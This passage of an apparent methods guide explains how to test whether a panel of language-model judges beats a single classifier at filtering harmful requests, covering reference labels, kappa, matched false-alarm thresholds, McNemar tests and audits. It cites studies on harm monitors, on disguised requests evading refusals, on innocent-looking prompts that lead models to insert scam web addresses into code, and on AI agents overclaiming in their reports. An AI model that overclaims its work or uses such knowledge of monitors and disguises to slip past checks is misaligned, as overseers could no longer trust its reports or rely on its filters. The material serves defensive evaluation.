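Using the majority verdict of several models as the reference label would save all this work, but it inflates the scores of panels that resemble the labelling models. Suppose five models label a test set, and their majority is wrong on 6% of requests. A panel of similar models that makes exactly the same mistakes scores 100% against these labels, although it is right on only 94% of requests. A single classifier gets that 6% right and errs on a different 3%. It is right on 97% of requests but scores 91%, because its correct answers on the 6% count as errors. The team would choose the panel even though the single classifier is more accurate.

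Kim and colleagues found the same kind of distortion on exam questions. When they used one model's answers as the answer key, models more accurate than that one looked worse than they were. Reference labels made by models are therefore least reliable for judging a classifier that is better than those models, which is the kind a team most wants to find.

The problem remains even when the labelling models agree closely. In *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), five models from five companies sorted 6,675 prompts from collections of malicious coding requests into CODE (requests for working software) and KNOWLEDGE (requests for information). All five agreed on 76.9% of prompts. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.767, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement.

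An earlier panel of five other models had sorted 3,133 of the same prompts. On the 3,031 that both panels could decide, they gave the same label 97.6% of the time. Young and Moody argue that the distinction between CODE and KNOWLEDGE must therefore be real rather than a quirk of particular models. That seems right, but the labels could still be wrong. One panel must have been wrong on each of the 72 prompts where they disagreed. Both panels also worked from the same instructions and the same eight examples, so they could have made the same mistakes on any number of the other 2,959. Young and Moody acknowledge that they have no human labels for comparison, and plan to collect some.

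The models also never judged whether a prompt was harmful. About a fifth of the prompts labelled CODE come from a collection of innocent-looking developer requests that can lead a model to put scam web addresses in its code. These requests state no bad intent, so a classifier that passes one may be applying its policy correctly. A team that treated the whole CODE set as harmful would count every such pass as a miss.

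Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all votes go to one label. In the RedCode collection, the majority label was CODE for all 160 prompts. Pairs of models agreed 85% of the time on average, but kappa was −0.08. Because 92.5% of individual votes were for CODE, chance alone would produce 86.1% agreement (0.925² + 0.075²). Ordinary traffic, which is 99% benign, can produce the same effect, so the team should report raw agreement alongside kappa.

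A team also should not choose panel members to raise kappa. Dropping the model that dissented most would have raised Young and Moody's kappa from 0.767 to 0.832, but it would also have changed the labels of 183 prompts, nearly all of them to a tie. Young and Moody consider that model's dissent useful on borderline prompts. This is plausible, but only human labels could show how often the dissent was right.

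### What a classifier learns from votes

A panel's votes can also serve as training data for a single classifier, which then gives roughly the panel's verdict in one call. Luong, Le and colleagues (2024) did this in *ToVo* with 10,000 prompts and their answers. Three models, drawn at random from a pool of six, voted on whether each text met criteria such as "hate" or "violent crimes", and the majority vote became the label. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the results.

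The version of the trained model that explains its verdicts matched its teachers' votes on new texts 89% to 96% of the time, depending on which moderation tool the criteria came from. Some of that agreement is probably easy to reach, since most texts meet few of the criteria.

The results were much worse against labels made by people. On BeaverTails, a manually labelled safety dataset, the trained model's F1 for unsafe texts was 0.410, and the panel's votes scored 0.413 on a sample of 200 texts. The similar scores suggest that the classifier learned the panel's reading of the criteria. In one clear case that Luong and colleagues describe, both the voters and the classifier tended to treat questions about how to prank someone as potentially unsafe, while the people who labelled BeaverTails mostly considered them safe.

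That may be more a difference of policy than a mistake. Broader descriptions of the criteria raised F1 only slightly, to 0.416. In either case, a team that had tested the classifier only against more of the panel's votes would have seen agreement of around 90% and noticed nothing wrong. A classifier trained on the panel's votes is worth adding to the comparison, provided that people label the test set.

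### Four methods at one false-alarm rate

The comparison needs at least four methods, because the panel could do better due to the additional calls rather than the different models.

| Method | Calls per request | Score | What could explain a gain over the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 1 | Its stated likelihood that the request breaks the policy | – |
| Same model, five samples | 5 | Average of the five likelihoods | Less random variation |
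| Predicted peers | 1 | Predicted number of "harmful" votes, 0 to 5 | The changed question |
| Panel of five models | 5 | Average of the members' likelihoods | Different models, or less random variation |

"Best single model" should include trained guard models as well as prompted judges. If one large model costs as much to run as the whole panel, the comparison should include it too. The predicted-peer prompt should be run on the same model as the first row, or readers could mistake a difference between models for an effect of the prompt.

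Taking five samples from one model instead of one will probably change few verdicts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports by AI agents eight times each, choosing among three labels. All eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the reports, and a single verdict matched the majority of eight 97.7% of the time. Repeated sampling therefore has little variation to average out, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong. If five samples still do as well as the panel, the team can stop looking for diverse members.

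The team should fix the panel's members and its rule for combining votes before it opens the final test set. Young and Moody decided against adding a sixth model to their panel, partly because they had already seen agreement figures and might have been choosing the model that improved them. The team has little need to try many rules. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built a program that uses 100 human-labelled examples to choose among four ways of using the votes. It chose a plain majority vote on all eight sets of factual claims they tried.

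Every method then needs a threshold that gives the same false-alarm rate on the tuning set. If the target is 1%, each method flags 50 of the 5,000 benign requests there, and its true rate could by chance be between about 0.7% and 1.3%. With 500 benign requests, the threshold would depend on only five false alarms, and the methods' true rates could easily differ by a factor of two or more.

The predicted-peer count takes only six values, so it may not have a threshold that flags exactly 1% of benign requests. Suppose a threshold of four predicted votes flags 0.6% of them and a threshold of three flags 1.8%. The team should then set the other methods to flag 0.6% and compare all four at that rate, since a likelihood score is easier to adjust than a count.

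The choice of benign requests used to set the threshold matters a great deal. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared monitors that read a model's internal activations with the model's own refusals, at equal false-alarm rates, across 15 open models. The table shows results for one such monitor, a linear probe that reads the activations at the end of the request.

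| Benign prompts used to set the threshold | Harmful prompts caught, compared with refusals |
|---|---|
| All of them | 2 points fewer |
| Only those with alarming words | 47 points more |
| Only those written like jailbreaks | 8 points fewer |

The threshold that produced the 47-point gain also made the probe flag 59% of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, while the models themselves refused 4% of them. A team could make the same mistake by tuning its threshold on requests about killing processes, so it should tune on a random sample of its own traffic instead.

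Mishra and colleagues set each threshold on the benign prompts in the test itself. This makes the false-positive rates exactly equal, but an operator can't set thresholds on traffic that hasn't arrived yet. Setting them on a separate set of prompts gives a more realistic comparison, even though the false-positive rates will then differ slightly on the test.

The team must also decide in advance what happens when a model gives no verdict. In Young and Moody's study, a provider's content filter blocked one model on 123 prompts, 115 of which came from a single collection of openly harmful requests. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, had to drop three OpenAI models from a test of answer judges because content filters blocked harmful-looking inputs. Excluding requests with missing verdicts would remove some of the clearest harmful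 ones from the test. Each missing verdict should instead count as whatever the live system would do, whether it would block the request, let it through or use the remaining votes.

### Testing the difference request by request

Every method labels the same requests, so the team can compare the methods one request at a time. Suppose the panel catches 398 of the 500 harmful requests in the final test, and the best single model catches 380.

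| | Single model catches it | Single model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Panel catches it | 368 | 30 |
| Panel misses it | 12 | 90 |

The 368 requests that both catch and the 90 that both miss don't help to choose between the methods. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the other 42. If the methods were equally good, each of those requests would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With b requests that only the panel catches and c that only the single model catches, the statistic is:

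(b − c)² / (b + c) = 18² / 42 = 7.7

If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.006). An exact binomial test gives 0.8% and is the better choice when b + c is below about 25. A team that compares three methods with the single model has three chances of a lucky result, so it should require a p-value below about 0.017, as this one is, instead of the usual 0.05.

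The p-value doesn't show how large the gain is. Here the panel catches 3.6 percentage points more of the harmful requests, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 6.1 points.

The gain could still come from a looser threshold, so the team should run the same test on the benign requests. Suppose the panel wrongly flags 62 of the 5,000 and the single model 50, with 32 flagged only by the panel and 20 only by the single model. McNemar's statistic is then 2.8 and p is about 0.10, which neither establishes a difference nor rules one out. The team can check more directly by lowering the single model's threshold until it also flags 62 benign requests. If it then catches 395 harmful requests, most of the panel's advantage came from flagging more requests.

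The test has to count each request as one observation. If a team counted each of five members' votes separately, the 30 and 12 could become 150 and 60, and the statistic would rise from 7.7 to 38.6 without any new evidence. Hossain and colleagues measured how often this error changes a conclusion. They had ten judges (five open models with two prompts each) compare pairs of answers, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs. On one group of questions, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the sets, compared with 52% for a test with one observation per pair. The gap varied by task and was 22 points on factual questions and at most 2 on mathematics.

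Mistakes in the reference labels can matter just as much, because only 42 requests decide the result. A third person should reread those requests without knowing which method caught each one. If five of the 30 requests that only the panel caught turn out to be benign, they become false alarms, the split becomes 25 to 12, and p rises to about 0.03.

### Where the gain comes from

A method can do better overall but worse for some users. Suppose the split of 30 to 12 consists of 28 to 4 in English and 2 to 8 in Tamil. The panel would then probably make the filter worse for Tamil speakers, though ten requests aren't enough to prove it (p ≈ 0.11). The team should label more Tamil requests before deciding.

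Small groups often have this problem. With five informative requests, even a split of five to nothing gives a p-value of 0.06. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six, all favouring the same method. The breakdown is therefore mainly useful for finding groups that need more data. A team that tests many groups should also expect a few to look bad by chance.

The results are worth breaking down by language and category of harm, with separate results for benign requests with alarming wording and harmful requests with a disguised purpose. These last two groups need extra test requests because ordinary traffic contains few of either. The results should include benign requests wrongly flagged as well as harmful requests caught. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of all benign requests might flag 20% of those that mention killing a process, and programmers would see most of the errors.

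How a harmful request is disguised can change the results more than any choice of method. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, models refused 64.8% of harmful requests with superficial rewording, such as slang or misspellings, but only 4.7% of those wrapped in an argument that made the request seem legitimate. They refused 32% of the whole set, which also included jailbreaks, and that rate is far from the rate for either group. A panel that gains ten points on misspelled requests and nothing on persuasive ones won't help an operator worried about fraud.

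### Auditing the verdicts that nobody disputes

Requests that split the panel's vote are the natural ones to send to a person. But reviewing only those would miss errors the judges share, and even very different judges can agree confidently and be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a fixed question instead of writing text. The language models also made nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

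The team should therefore also draw a random sample of unanimous verdicts and mix them with split ones, so that the reviewers can't tell which are which. It should sample "harmful" and "benign" verdicts separately. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026) shows why in an audit of 60 of a judge's verdicts on whether answers were correct. Two reviewers who didn't know the judge's verdicts found that all 16 of the answers it had accepted were correct, but so were 10 of the 44 it had rejected, so an audit of accepted answers alone would have found no errors.

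Finding no errors in a sample doesn't mean there are none. If a share p of verdicts is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random verdicts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3 divided by n. For 300 verdicts the bound is 1.0%, and for the 16 accepted answers it is 17%.

Whether a bound of 1% is good enough depends on which verdicts the team sampled. For unanimous "harmful" verdicts, it means that at least 99% of the blocked requests were harmful. For unanimous "benign" verdicts, it is much less informative because harmful requests are rare. In traffic of 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, the panel with shared errors described earlier unanimously passes about 8,200. An error rate of 1% among those would mean 82 missed requests, so the audit could not rule out a filter that misses most of the harmful requests. A bound of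 0.1% would still allow eight misses, and establishing it would require checking 3,000 requests without finding an error.

The 500 harmful requests in the final test are a better place to look for unanimous misses. If all five members pass 60 of them, the panel's unanimous miss rate is 12%, with a margin of error of about three points. That estimate applies only to the kinds of request in the test set, so the team still needs the audit of live traffic to find kinds it hadn't thought of.

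The audit should continue after launch because a panel can change even if its operator does nothing. Three of Young and Moody's five models ran on a service that can replace a model without notice.

### Warning signs and the price of a catch

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The panel wins on labels made by models but not on human labels | The panel resembles the models that did the labelling | Discard the model-made labels and repeat the comparison |
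| The predicted-peer verdict almost always equals the model's own | The model projects its view onto its peers | Run the peers on requests where the two verdicts differ |
| The panel catches more harmful requests and also flags more benign ones | A looser threshold | Move the single model to the same false-alarm rate |
| Five samples of one model do as well as the panel | The gain comes from averaging out random variation | Try two or three samples, or one more consistent model |
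| Most votes are unanimous, but the audit keeps finding errors | Members share errors | Replace a member with one that gets those requests right |
| Missing verdicts cluster on harmful requests | Refusals or a provider's content filter | Rerun those requests through another provider |
| The panel does well in the test but flags far more live traffic | A cue in the live prompt, such as an earlier filter's label, or a change in the requests | Read the full prompts that the members receive |

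If the panel passes these checks, the remaining question is whether the gain is worth the cost. A panel of five needs 40,000 more calls than a single model per 10,000 requests. If 100 of those requests are harmful, a gain of 3.6 points means catching 3.6 more of them, which takes about 11,000 extra calls per catch, or about 37,000 at the low end of the interval. At a tenth of a cent per call, each additional catch would cost $11 to $37. That is cheap for stopping a request for help with a weapon, but probably too much for stopping a request for an insulting joke.

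If 5% of requests were near the single model's threshold, running the panel only on those would cut the extra calls from 40,000 to 2,000. This arrangement can't correct the single model's confident mistakes, so it may lose some of the full panel's gain, and the team has to test it as a separate method.

A panel is worth using if it beats both the best single model and five samples from that model at the same false-alarm rate, and if even the low end of its estimated gain justifies the cost of the extra calls. It should also do no worse in any language or category that the operator has to protect. A predicted-peer prompt needs no extra calls, so it only has to catch more harmful requests than the model's own stated likelihood does at the same false-alarm rate.
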